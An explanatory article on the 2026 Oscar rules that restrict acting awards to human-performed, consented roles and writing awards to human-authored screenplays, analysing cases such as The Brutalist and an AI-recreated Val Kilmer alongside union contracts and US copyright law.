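# The 2026 Oscar rules barring AI-generated performances and screenplays

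## The rules announced in May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, published the rules for its 99th awards. They are the first Oscar rules to set conditions on artificial intelligence (AI) in performances and scripts. Only roles demonstrably performed by humans, with their consent, are now eligible for acting awards, and only human-authored screenplays are eligible for writing awards. Filmmakers may still use generative AI, but the Academy reserved the right to ask how they used it.

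The conditions apply to feature films whose qualifying run, the cinema release a film needs to compete, falls between 1 January and 31 December 2026, according to the Academy's press release, *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026). The ceremony is in March 2027, according to Reuters' *AI actors and writers will be ineligible for Oscars* (2026). Because the Academy publishes its rules in spring for a year that began in January, the makers of a film that opened in February 2026 could not have read the conditions before its release.

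It will make little difference to most of those films. A production with a human cast and screenwriter has nothing to change, though its producers may have to answer questions. The conditions matter to films that credit a synthetic performer (a computer-generated character presented as an actor and not based on one identifiable person), rely on a digital replica (a computer-generated copy of a real person's face, body or voice), or use a script that came partly from a text generator. They apply to only six awards, four for acting and two for writing, out of the 24 that the Academy gives in a normal year.

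### How the Academy makes its rules

The Academy has more than 11,000 members in 19 branches, most of which correspond to a craft, such as acting, writing, film editing or animation. Members of the acting and writing branches choose the nominees in their own fields, and all voting members choose the winners. Each branch now elects three members of the Board of Governors, which runs the organisation. Before the 2026–27 board year, three branches, including Animation, had fewer seats, according to *The Academy Elects 2026-2027 Board of Governors* (2026).

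Rule changes usually start with a branch's executive committee, which recommends changes to the rules for that branch's awards. The Awards Committee, a committee of the Board of Governors, takes these recommendations and formulates the rules. Jennifer Fox of the Producers Branch chairs the committee for 2026–27, according to the Academy release *Lynette Howell Taylor Re-elected Academy President* (2026). The Board then makes the final decision, and no branch may apply a rule of its own before the Board approves it. The process repeats every year, and approved rules can still change.

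In the rulebook, Rule Two covers eligibility for every film. The special rules that follow apply to individual categories, and the branches largely shape them. The three AI provisions are in Rule Two, Rule Six on acting and Rule Twenty-Four on writing.

### The wording of the three provisions

The press release from the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences summarizes the provisions. The full clauses are in the complete 99th rules, and *Only films with human actors, writers, will be eligible for Oscar nomination* (2026), a post on the weblog disassociated, reproduces them. The table compares those clauses with the ones they replaced or extended in the complete 98th rules.

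| Rule | 98th Oscars (films of 2025) | 99th Oscars (films of 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Two: all films | Generative AI and other digital tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination. The Academy and its branches judge each achievement in the light of "the degree to which a human was at the heart of the creative authorship". | The same wording, with an addition. "If questions arise" about that use of generative AI, the Academy keeps a right to ask the filmmakers about "the nature of the use and human authorship". |
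| Six: acting | "Uncredited performances will not be considered eligible." | Eligibility is for "only roles credited in the film's legal billing" and, as a further condition, "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent". |
| Twenty-Four: writing | "An explicit screenwriting credit must be present in the film's legal billing." | The same condition, and in addition "the screenplay must be human-authored". |

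Under the acting clause, a role must meet three conditions. It must appear in the film's legal billing, meaning the credits that the filmmakers are contractually required to give. A human must have performed it, and that person must have consented. The word "demonstrably" also requires proof that a human performed the role.

The writing clause is much less detailed. It doesn't define authorship, specify how much a person must have written, or include the word "demonstrably". The Academy wrote in its press release that the rules "codify" the requirement, which suggests it already expected human authorship. The 98th rules offer some support for this reading. They kept credited companies and "entities of any kind" out of the writing categories, so a film could hardly have won by crediting its script to software. But they did not cover the likelier case of a person who put their own name to AI-generated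 pages.

The addition to Rule Two gives the Academy a loosely defined power to question entrants. It lists no documents, sets no deadline for an answer and states no penalty for refusing one. The press release omits the words "if questions arise," so someone who read only the release might expect the Academy to question entrants routinely. The full clause describes a more occasional process, in which the Academy makes a request after a doubt arises. It does not specify who may raise the doubt.

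### The 2025 wording and what prompted it

Screenwriters made AI an issue in their 2023 strike, and the argument over AI at the Oscars became heated early in 2025, when it emerged that several contenders had used AI on their actors' voices. *The Brutalist* had used Respeecher to correct some of its Hungarian dialogue. The A.V. Club's *The Oscars might start requiring films to disclose their AI use* reported that *Emilia Pérez* credited the same tool and that *Maria* used a different one for some of its vocals. Adrien Brody, whose Hungarian the software had refined, won Best Actor, as Creative Bloq's *Does the Oscars' AI ban really mean anything?* noted a year later. Tilly Norwood, a synthetic performer, debuted later in 2025, and by the spring of 2026 a film with an AI-rendered Val Kilmer was forthcoming.

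The Academy first looked at disclosure of AI use, which producers could report on an optional form. In February 2025 the trade paper Variety, quoted in Outlook India's *Academy To Make It Mandatory For Films To Mention AI Usage*, reported that governors and branch executive committees were studying how each craft used AI, with the aim of making disclosure compulsory. The Academy's Science and Technology Council, which advises on the technical side of film and assesses industry standards according to *Academy's Science and Technology Council Adds New Members* (2023), was drafting language.

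On 21 April 2025 the Academy announced, in *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* (2025), that the Board had approved the "neither help nor harm" wording on the council's recommendation. The disclosure form stayed optional, as Macao News (2025) noted. A year later, the Academy added a right to request information. Filmmakers still have no general duty to disclose AI use, but entrants can no longer treat it as wholly private.

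Under the 2025 wording, using AI neither helps nor harms a film's chances, but voters should consider how far a human was at the heart of the film. These provisions are consistent if the first concerns tools and the second concerns authorship. A lack of human authorship may well count against a film, whichever tool was used instead. A voter could therefore admire a heavily processed film in which a director had plainly made the choices, and mark down another in which hardly anyone had.

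The wording set no minimum level of human contribution for eligibility, and it left members to weigh that contribution when they voted by secret ballot. A member who did not care about authorship could ignore the wording without anyone knowing.

### From a voting judgement to an eligibility test

For six awards, the 2026 rules turn a judgement that voters made when assessing the quality of eligible works into an eligibility test that a work must pass before anyone may vote for it.

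To compete for an Oscar, a film must first meet general requirements such as length and cinema release. Each achievement in it must then satisfy the special rule for its category. The Academy draws up reminder lists of what is eligible; under its 98th rules, the acting list could include up to ten actresses and ten actors from each film. The branch then votes on nominations, and the whole membership votes on the winner.

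For the films of 2025, the AI wording applied only at the last two stages. If a supporting role had been largely synthetic but credited to a human performer, no AI clause would have kept it off the reminder list. Members of the Actors Branch would have had to decide whether so little acting deserved a nomination. A character with no human behind it would have had trouble qualifying even then, since the Academy gives its awards to individuals and the acting prizes to an actor or actress. For the films of 2026, the question comes up one stage earlier, and a role that fails the test does not belong on the list, regardless of its quality.

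The rules for screenplays changed in the same way. In 2025, a credited script with a lot of AI-generated text could go to the Writers Branch, whose members could choose whether to hold that against it. Under the 2026 rules, someone must first decide whether the script is human-authored.

Under the 98th rules, the executive committees of the Actors and Writers Branches decided eligibility in their own categories, and the Awards Committee could step in to keep decisions consistent. If the same arrangement holds, a small group now judges the human role in a work, which used to be left to a whole branch. Voters can give "the degree to which a human was at the heart" of a work whatever weight they like, but an eligibility test requires a yes or no, which is awkward when the work combines human and AI contributions.

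An achievement can also fail the test late in the process. Under the rules for the 98th Academy Awards, the Academy could declare an achievement ineligible after it had been shortlisted or nominated, and the category then went ahead with one fewer entry. An actor could therefore still lose a nomination if doubts about the performance arose in February.

Lynette Howell Taylor, the Academy's president, told the Associated Press that the Academy would always "put human authorship at the center of our awards eligibility process" (*Oscars organization expands international film eligibility, addresses AI in new rules*, Daily Herald). In 2025, the Academy had listed human authorship as one of the things to consider "when choosing which movie to award".

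Under Rule Two, voters must still consider human authorship when they judge a performance or script that passes the eligibility test. An actor whose accent an engineer has adjusted with software may well be eligible, but a voter may still think less of the accent. In the other 18 awards, from directing to sound, human authorship remains a matter for voters to judge, though the Academy now has the right to ask questions about it.

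### What the press got wrong

Some coverage described these conditions as a ban on AI. Creative Bloq's headline uses the phrase "AI ban", although its article describes the Academy's approach as flexible. Advanced Television (2026) correctly reported that the Academy issued no broader ban and that the "neither help nor harm" wording still applies outside acting and writing. Macao News made the opposite mistake in 2025 when it reported that films made with the help of AI would "now be eligible". Such films were already eligible, and Brody had won his Oscar for one the month before.

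An AI-generated performance or screenplay does not disqualify the whole film. The acting clause applies to individual roles, and the writing clause governs entry to "either Writing category". If a film has a synthetic performer in a supporting part, that part is ineligible, but the human lead can still compete for Best Actress and the film for Best Picture or cinematography. A film whose script is ineligible can also still compete in other categories. Some coverage described the rules as broader than this. Wellings (2026), in *Oscars say AI cannot win awards for acting and writing*, wrote that a film needs human acting and a human script to be eligible for any nomination. Binns and Thomas (2026), in *Most mainstream films already use AI*, described films with AI-generated actors as ineligible, though they correctly added that the Academy had not banned AI. The headline in disassociated also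 referred to "films", although the clauses below it cover only roles and writing entries.

Under Rule Two of the 98th Academy Awards rules, the Academy kept a general right to deem any submission ineligible. It can therefore reject a whole film, although the acting and writing clauses alone do not disqualify one.

The Academy requires a screenplay to be "human-authored", and the last misreading is to add "entirely" or "wholly", which makes the rule much stricter. Binns and Thomas add "demonstrably", which belongs to the acting clause. The Associated Press, in a report in the Daily Herald, found the screenplay rule less ambiguous than the one on performances. That is true for a script written entirely by software, but if a writer reworked a scene outline or a page of dialogue from a chatbot, the committee has to decide how much AI-generated material is too much.

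## Deciding whether a performance is eligible

The acting clause requires legal billing, human performance, proof of that performance and consent, but it defines none of them. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences did not define them when it announced the rule either. When the Associated Press asked about an AI recreation of the late Val Kilmer, the Academy's chief executive, Bill Kramer, said "we will review that on a case-by-case basis", the Daily Herald reported.

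The clause doesn't mention AI either. Eligibility depends on whether a human performed the role, so a character that animators built by hand twenty years ago raises the same question as one made with a video generator.

### The role is in the legal billing

An actor with an ordinary contract and a named part automatically meets the legal billing requirement. An uncredited cameo fails it, as it would have failed the previous year's rule. The new requirement may be slightly stricter than the old bar on uncredited performances, because a production can name somebody in the closing credits without being contractually obliged to, and such a courtesy credit is arguably not legal billing.

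Digital work complicates eligibility because several people can help create one character. Suppose a double acts a scene, an effects team puts a star's face on the double, and the production credits only the star. Read literally, the clause requires a credit for the role but doesn't specify whose name it must carry, so the double isn't necessarily ineligible. In its rules for the 98th awards, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences (2025) reserved the right to decide credits itself, regardless of contracts, and to withhold an award until the parties had settled a dispute. If it has kept those powers, it could in principle recognise the double, though that would be a bold use of them.

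A company could also promise a synthetic performer a credit above the title by contract, since the billing condition doesn't require the name to belong to a human. But the role would then fail the next condition.

### A human performed it

Tilly Norwood is a synthetic performer created by the production company Particle6. In March 2026 an Instagram post in Norwood's name announced a music video and added "Can't wait to go to the Oscars!", according to Michigan Public's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026). If Norwood took a part in a feature film, and software generated the face, movement and voice, the performance would clearly be ineligible because no human would have performed the role.

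Particle6 could object that people made Norwood by writing instructions, rejecting bad results and keeping good ones. The objection has a little support in the Academy's 98th rules, which described animation as a human craft that produces "a performance from inanimate objects", so a person can apparently create a performance without acting. But the acting prizes are for a performance by an actor or actress, and somebody who picks the best of forty generated takes is doing something closer to directing or editing. The objection would be much stronger if an actor had spoken Norwood's lines and supplied its facial movements. That actor might well be eligible, because Norwood would then be a sort of digital costume.

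Eligibility is harder to decide when AI supplied only part of a performance, because the clause requires that humans performed the role but not that they performed all or most of it. The nearest thing to a precedent is the dubbing provision in the 98th rules, which made a performance ineligible if another actor had dubbed all of its dialogue. Dubbed singing didn't disqualify a performance unless the whole performance was singing. Rami Malek won Best Actor for *Bohemian Rhapsody* (2018) although most of the singing came from Freddie Mercury's recordings and a soundalike. The Academy has therefore accepted a lot of substitution, and a committee that continued to do so would exclude a role only when software had supplied nearly all of some essential part of it. A committee more worried about AI could be stricter under the same wording.

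Adrien Brody's performance in *The Brutalist* (2024) is the best-known partial case. Brody plays a Hungarian architect who emigrates to the United States and speaks mostly English, with some Hungarian. The film's editor, Dávid Jancsó, a native Hungarian speaker, said in January 2025 that Brody and his co-star Felicity Jones had recorded their voices for Respeecher's voice-conversion software. Jancsó then fed in his own voice to correct sounds that English speakers find difficult, and he estimated that most of their Hungarian dialogue contained some of his voice. After criticism, the director, Brady Corbet, replied that the work had refined certain vowels and letters, that it had not changed the English dialogue, and that the performances were the actors' own.

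Brody would almost certainly pass the 2026 test. He played the part on camera in both languages. The software changed how some syllables sounded, but those syllables also came from a person, Jancsó, whose pronunciation it converted to Brody's voice. This is more like very fine-grained dubbing than generating a performance, and dubbing a fraction of the dialogue has not disqualified anyone. If Jancsó had recorded the entire role, Brody would have been ineligible under the old dubbing provision, however natural the result, because every line would have been Jancsó's work even though the audience heard Brody's voice.

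### Techniques that mix an actor with software

In motion capture, cameras and sensors record an actor's movements, often including the face, and animators transfer them to a digital body. The actor supplies the timing, gestures, expressions and usually the voice, while the animators create everything the audience sees and clean up or replace some of the recorded movement. The Associated Press cited Andy Serkis, who played Gollum in the *Lord of the Rings* films, as an example of a human collaborating with technology on a performance. He is a good example partly because animators made much of Gollum's facial movement by hand, using film of Serkis as their guide.

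Few people would deny that Serkis performed Gollum. It is less clear that an actor performed a character when a generative model replaces the animators and adds expressions the actor never made. The clause contains no measure of how closely the finished character must follow the actor, so a committee would have to compare the two and judge for itself.

De-aging changes less. The actor plays the scene at their real age, and effects artists, or a model trained on old footage, make the face younger. The entertainment site Pajiba wondered whether de-aging would count as an AI intrusion on a performance. Past nominations suggest that Academy members don't mind it. Al Pacino and Joe Pesci were both nominated for *The Irishman* (2019), in which effects artists made them look decades younger while trying to preserve their performances on set. But a model that rebuilds a young face from old films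 could add a smile the actor gave forty years earlier in a different part, which would be a human performance but not a performance of this role.

With face replacement, one role can have two or more performers. In the early part of *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* (2008), other actors supplied the body, and the effects team added an aged digital head driven by Brad Pitt's expressions. Pitt earned a Best Actor nomination. In *Rogue One* (2016), Guy Henry played and voiced Grand Moff Tarkin, and the effects team replaced his face with that of Peter Cushing, who had originated the role and died in 1994.

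It is fairly clear who did the main acting in both films. The clause uses the plural "humans", so a shared role may still be eligible, but an acting nomination names one individual. If one actor supplies the body and voice and another supplies the face, the rule offers no way to choose between them, and the more famous actor will usually have the better billing.

The 98th rules opened the acting categories to a performance "in any role" and did not require the performer to appear on screen, so a voice role in an ordinary animated film could qualify. Voters have never nominated one, but because of taste rather than eligibility. The eligibility of a human voice under a generated face is less certain. One example is *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, which has human voices and which *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race* (El Khyat, 2026) described as a film created using generative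 AI. In such a role, the actor supplies all the speech and software supplies the expressions. Animators supply the expressions in a conventional cartoon, and nobody considers the voice actor's work less human as a result. A committee could reasonably accept the voice as the performance, but it could also decide that half of the role had no performer.

Whether a performance dubbed with AI is eligible depends on where the new speech came from. In voice conversion, a second person speaks the lines and software changes them into the first actor's voice. In voice cloning, a system that has learned the actor's voice generates the lines from text, without a second speaker. The old dubbing provision covers dialogue dubbed by "another actor", so it would apply to a role revoiced entirely through conversion, but probably not to one revoiced by a clone, since a clone isn't an actor. The new requirement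 of human performance only partly fills that gap, because an actor who was on camera in every scene has clearly performed something, even if a clone later supplied every word.

The version of the film matters too. The 98th rules based eligibility on the version shown in the qualifying run, so an actor who spoke their own lines in that version should not lose eligibility because a distributor later commissioned a French dub with a cloned voice. Later changes to the qualifying version, however, put an achievement's eligibility at risk.

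### Someone can demonstrate it

A finished film is weaker evidence than it used to be that its actors performed in it, because a good replica looks and sounds like the person it copies. Rottenberg reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Oscars tighten AI rules, emphasizing human authorship* that voice cloning and digital doubles were becoming more common in film production. The word "demonstrably" in the rules therefore points to evidence from outside the finished film.

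A conventional shoot produces plenty of evidence, including camera footage, sound recordings and a crew who watched the scenes happen. The submission process covers how a production assembles this into a provenance record. If a performance has been heavily altered, the record also has to show that the expressions in the final cut are the actor's. Footage of the actor on set doesn't prove this by itself, so somebody has to compare the original recording with the finished shot.

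A role would be ineligible if the production could offer only its own assurance that a human performed it. This would most likely affect a voice actor who recorded alone at home and kept no files, on a film whose makers also had a clone of the actor's voice. Even if the performance was genuine, the production might be unable to prove it.

An eligible role must be "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", but the Academy hasn't said how strong the proof must be or what happens when the evidence is evenly balanced. The wording seems to put the risk on the entrant, because a role that nobody can show was performed by a human is not "demonstrably" so. In practice, a production may never have to show anything, because the Academy's power to request information applies when questions arise. The requirement probably won't matter for an actor in a plain drama. It is also unclear whether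 "demonstrably" applies only to the performing or also to the consent. If it covers both, a production needs a record of what its actors agreed to.

### The performer consented

An actor who signs a contract and plays the part has consented in the ordinary sense, so for most roles the consent requirement adds nothing to the requirement of human performance. Consent matters when a production reuses or changes a person's performance.

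A studio might reuse an actor's motion-capture recordings from one film to animate a new character in another without asking. Although a human performed those movements, the role should be ineligible because the actor never agreed to this use. Eligibility is less clear when an actor plays a part willingly but learns at the premiere that software has changed the delivery of a major scene. The actor agreed to perform, but not to the altered performance, and the clause doesn't specify which kind of consent counts. Requiring consent to the finished performance would protect actors better, but oddly, the penalty for altering it without permission would fall partly on the actor, who would lose the chance of a nomination.

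The Academy also hasn't said whether a general clause in a contract is enough, or whether an actor can withdraw consent after filming. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, said the harder question alongside the Oscar rules is whether the people whose likenesses, voices and labour AI draws on consented. The acting clause answers only a small part of that, because "their" in the clause refers to the humans who performed the role. When the actors' union SAG-AFTRA condemned Tilly Norwood in September 2025, it objected that Norwood's makers had used a program trained on the work of countless performers without permission. Those performers did not play Norwood's roles, so the consent condition doesn't protect them. A human actor whose face was de-aged by a model trained in the same way would probably be eligible.

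### Val Kilmer and the consent of an estate

The Kilmer recreation is in *As Deep as the Grave*, a historical drama about two archaeologists in the 1920s. The filmmakers had cast Kilmer as Father Fintan, a Catholic priest and Native American spiritualist, but he was too ill to film, and he died in 2025. The production company, First Line Films, then used generative AI to create his likeness. In ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026), the filmmakers said that his estate approved the project, supplied material for it and received payment. LiFO's *Ο Βαλ Κίλμερ «επιστρέφει» στο σινεμά μέσω τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026) reported that they also have his children's consent.

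Sempere (2026) reported in *As deep as the grave* that an AI recreation of Val Kilmer, based on archive footage, voice recordings and family material, appears for nearly an hour of a three-hour film. He looks notably younger than he did when he died, and in December the director, Coerte Voorhees, was still cutting the film down from a reported four and a half hours, according to The A.V. Club's *Cinematic necromancers say AI Val Kilmer could be "an Avatar moment"* (2026). Voorhees compared the recreation to the arrival of *Avatar* or *Star Wars*.

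The Independent's *Oscars cracking down on AI in latest awards update* (2026) presented the new rules as excluding Kilmer's performance. The Academy declined to say whether it was eligible because the filmmakers had not submitted the film. The Associated Press suggested that eligibility might depend on whether the film credits the role to Kilmer or to something else.

The Independent is very probably right about the wording, and the credit makes little difference. The filmmakers have an unusually good case on consent, because Kilmer accepted this part while he was alive and his family supports the recreation. But even if the Academy agreed that his consent to play a priest also covered letting software play him, the role would still lack a human performance. Kilmer never filmed a scene as Father Fintan, and his old recordings show him in other parts and at home. His estate can't supply the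 missing performance by licensing his face and voice.

If a stand-in had supplied the movement or speech for Kilmer's likeness, as Guy Henry did for Cushing's, there would be a human performance to consider. But any nomination should go to the stand-in, because the performance would be theirs.

An estate's consent could still matter if an actor died partway through filming. Actors can win Oscars posthumously, as Heath Ledger did for *The Dark Knight* (2008), though he had finished his role. Paul Walker died during the filming of *Furious 7* (2015), and the filmmakers completed his part with his brothers as stand-ins and a digital version of his face. In a film like that, the actor has performed much of the role and plainly consented to do so, and the estate's approval would cover the digital completion. Whether that would be enough depends on how the Academy reads "their consent", which most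 naturally means the performer's own, and on how much of the role the actor had finished, for which the rule gives no figure.

First Line Films expects to release the film in 2027. If its qualifying run is that year, Kilmer's role would fall under the rules for the 100th Oscars rather than the 99th, and the Academy may word those rules differently.

### What the actors' union requires

The contracts between the studios and SAG-AFTRA, which represents American screen actors, define many of the things the Academy left undefined. According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024), a bulletin on the 2023 contract, a synthetic performer must be wholly synthetic and not based on an actual performer. A digital character made to resemble an actual performer is a digital replica. A digital character with a live performer's voice is not a synthetic performer, whatever it looks like.

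The union's members ratified a new four-year agreement in 2026, with 91.4% in favour, according to Screen Daily. The agreement defines a synthetic performer in much the same way, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*.

Consent is the main safeguard for replicas. Under basic terms dating from 2023, an employer owns the replica material it creates from an actor's work on a film, but can't use the replica without the actor's consent and, in most cases, further payment, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024). The terms cover voices as well as faces. A request for consent has to be clear and conspicuous, so a producer can no longer hide it in the small print. But SAG-AFTRA told its members that a producer may refuse to hire an actor who won't let the production make a replica. The 2026 agreement adds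 provisions to these terms to strengthen consent and compensation, according to the union's statement in Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026).

A consent requirement can't limit the use of synthetic performers, since there is no identifiable person to ask, so the union bargained for other limits. The studios accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and said they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The contract doesn't define that phrase. A producer must show that the synthetic performer would be more valuable than either a union actor or a digital replica of one, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. If the two sides can't agree, the union may go to arbitration and seek more in damages than a human would have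 earned for the part.

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects these terms to keep synthetic performers the exception. RedShark News reported that critics inside the union think the test is too vague to hold up and expect studios to push its limits.

The Academy has not adopted the union's definitions. Its acting clause uses neither "synthetic performer" nor "digital replica" and doesn't refer to any union contract. SAG-AFTRA's terms govern whether a production may use a digital performer and whom it must pay, while the Academy's rules govern whether a role can win an Oscar. A studio could satisfy the union that a synthetic performer brought significant additional value, and the role would still be ineligible. An actor could consent to a replica and be paid in full for it, but still have no performance to enter. A foreign actor without a SAG-AFTRA contract can meet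 the Academy's conditions by playing the part.

The committee could still borrow from the union on consent, since the union's contracts are much more specific than the clause. A clear and conspicuous agreement to a particular use is a sensible standard. The union's definition of a synthetic performer would be less useful. Under the union's bulletin, a digital character with one live voice is not a synthetic performer, but one live voice doesn't establish that a human performed the whole role.

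### Six performances under the 2026 conditions

The table applies the 2026 wording to six performances as though each film were competing under it. The results are interpretations, since the Academy has not ruled on any of these roles under that wording.

| Performance | In the legal billing? | Did a human perform the role? | Can the filmmakers demonstrate it? | Did the performer consent? | Likely result |
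|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilly Norwood in a fully generated film role (hypothetical) | Possibly, if a contract requires the credit | No | No | There is no performer to give consent | Ineligible |
| Val Kilmer, *As Deep as the Grave* | Depends on the final credits | No. He never filmed the part | No | He accepted the part when alive, and his estate approved the recreation | Ineligible |
| Adrien Brody, *The Brutalist* | Yes | Yes, with AI changes to some Hungarian sounds | Yes, from the original footage and sound | Yes. He also recorded his voice for the software | Eligible |
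| Andy Serkis as Gollum, *The Lord of the Rings* | Yes | Yes, though animators made much of the facial movement | Yes, by comparing film of Serkis with the finished shots | Yes | Probably eligible |
| Joe Pesci, *The Irishman* | Yes | Yes, beneath a younger digital face | Yes, from the original footage | Yes | Eligible |
| Guy Henry as Tarkin, *Rogue One* | Yes | Yes, beneath Peter Cushing's face | Yes, from footage of Henry | Henry did, and Cushing's estate approved the likeness | Henry probably eligible, Cushing ineligible |

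## Deciding whether a screenplay is human-authored

The writing clause leaves "human-authored" undefined, so a committee has to settle what authorship means before it can decide whether a script qualifies.

### What the phrase could mean

On the strictest reading, no AI-generated text may enter the writing at any stage. A writer who asked a chatbot for an outline and then discarded it would be ineligible for a nomination, even if none of its words remained in the screenplay. The clause gives this reading little support, because it sets a condition for the screenplay, not for everything the writer read while working on it. The reading also fits poorly with Rule Two's neutrality towards AI tools.

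A slightly milder version would allow the use of AI as long as a person wrote every word of the finished script. The wording could mean this, since most people who call a novel human-authored would be surprised to find machine-written paragraphs in it. But the Academy did not include "entirely" or "wholly", and a rule this strict would disqualify a 120-page script for one generated line.

A more lenient committee could require only that a screenplay be human-authored in substance. The plot, the characters and nearly all of the dialogue would have to come from the writer, and the committee would overlook the rest. This is closest to Rule Two, which treats human authorship as a matter of degree. The Next Web took roughly this view when it reported that writers may use AI as they use research, outlines or conversations with collaborators. It attributed the principle to an "Affidavit of Human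 Origin", but the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' press release mentions no such document, so this is a reporter's interpretation.

On the loosest reading, a screenplay is human-authored if a person told the software what to write and approved the result. Almost every script would then pass, because somebody always types the request and accepts the pages. This reading also conflicts with how film credits work, since producers don't get a writing credit for commissioning scripts, sending them back with notes and approving the final draft.

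The Academy's text excludes a script that software wrote alone and comes close to excluding one that a person only approved. It sets no threshold for scripts that combine human and AI writing. A committee of working screenwriters will probably look at the substance of the person's contribution, because their profession already judges credits that way, but the clause doesn't require this. The committee could also borrow from the union contract that covers most Hollywood screenwriting or from US copyright law, although neither was written to decide whether a screenplay qualifies for an Oscar.

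### The Writers Guild contract

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), a pair of allied unions for American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. AI was a key issue, as the screenwriter John August told a Federal Trade Commission panel soon afterwards. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the WGA demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts or serve as source material, and that nobody use members' work to train it. The union won most of what it wanted on source material and compromised on writing, but on training it kept only the right to continue disputing the practice.

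Under Article 72 of the WGA's contract with the studios, set out in the *2023 MBA MOA* (2023), neither generative AI nor older kinds of AI can be a "writer", because neither is a person. Text they produce isn't "literary material", the contract's term for the outlines, drafts and scripts that earn a writer pay and credit. A studio can't make a writer use a text generator, and a writer may choose to use one only with the studio's consent. One writer told LAist that every writer he knew loathed AI, but that the union was leaving room for future uses such as research.

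Under the provision that matters most for the Oscars, a script by a writer who has that consent counts as literary material, not AI-produced material, even if the writer used generative AI while writing or included generated material in the script. Article 72 sets no limit on how much of the script the software may have written.

In one of the contract's worked examples, a studio generates a nearly complete screenplay and hires a writer to rewrite it. The studio must pay at least the minimum for a new screenplay, plus the extra sum due to a writer who starts with no assigned material. The generated script doesn't count as source material when the WGA determines the credits. These rules are a sensible way to stop studios from generating a bad draft and paying a writer the lower fee for a rewrite. But they make a "Written by" credit poor evidence of human authorship, because the union deliberately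 ignores the software's contribution.

The current agreement runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. It preserves all the 2023 protections, according to the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary updated in November 2026. The memorandum that the WGA (2026) signed with the studios changes only one paragraph of Article 72. Studios must now notify the union if they license scripts to an outside company to train a commercial AI system, which has no bearing on who wrote a script. The memorandum lists the Academy among the companies that the studios' negotiators represented. As an employer of writers, the Academy has therefore agreed that software can't be a writer, but it hasn't made the contract part of its awards rules.

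Most of the disclosure goes from studio to writer. Under Article 72, a studio that instructs a writer to work from generated material must disclose where it came from. The WGA describes this duty more broadly. Its guide, *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, applies it to AI-generated notes on a draft, and its November summary applies it to anything that incorporates AI-generated material. The difference could matter when a second writer takes over a script that the first writer based on a generated draft. Since the contract treats the rewritten script as the first writer's literary material, a studio might argue that it has nothing to disclose. The second writer could then assure the Academy in good faith that people wrote the whole script.

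Writers must ask the studio before they use AI, but Article 72 doesn't require anyone to tell the audience or the Academy about it.

The contract is stricter than the Academy's wording about small uses of AI and more lenient about large ones. A writer who looks up a train timetable with a chatbot without asking the studio may have broken the contract, though this barely affects whether the script counts as human-authored. A writer who edits an AI-generated draft with the studio's consent has not broken the contract but may still fail the Academy's test.

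### US copyright law

Copyright law is closer to the Academy's concern because it deals with authorship rather than pay. The main official guidance is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its second part, published that January, covers works made with generative AI. The Office wrote it after an inquiry that drew more than 10,000 comments.

Copyright protects AI output "only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). This can happen when a person's own work is still perceptible in the output, or when a person creatively arranges or modifies it, but not through prompting alone.

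The Office reasons that a prompt leaves too many choices to the software. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report* describes the Office's example, a detailed prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe. The resulting picture included a human hand and clothes beneath the robe, neither of which the prompt had specified. The same reasoning applies to scripts. A request for a tense argument between a father and daughter lets the software decide what they say, which is most of a screenwriter's job.

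In the Copyright Office's view, repeating and refining a prompt doesn't make someone an author, because the Supreme Court has decided that effort alone isn't enough. But the Office limited its conclusion about prompts to "current generally available technology" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025), so it could change its position if later systems gave users closer control. The Office is more accepting of AI assistance. Using AI to enhance a person's own expression leaves the copyright intact, according to Linklaters' *Copyrightability of AI Generated Materials and US Copyright Law*, but a work in which AI made the expressive choices doesn't qualify.

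The courts have settled only the case of a work made entirely by AI. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture that he said his AI system had created on its own. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The appeals court's requirement of a human author therefore stands, but the justices could still consider the issue in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026). The ruling is little help with a script that a person and a chatbot wrote together, because Thaler's system had made the picture entirely by itself (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case*, 2026).

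*Allen v. Perlmutter* may be more useful. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. He sued after the Copyright Office refused to register it. He argues that his more than 600 prompts were a sufficient creative contribution and that AI is a tool like a camera, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. In January 2026, the government asked the court to rule against him without a trial, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The case was still undecided that July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). If Allen wins, screenwriters could argue that hundreds of careful prompts make a script human-authored too, though the Academy wouldn't have to agree.

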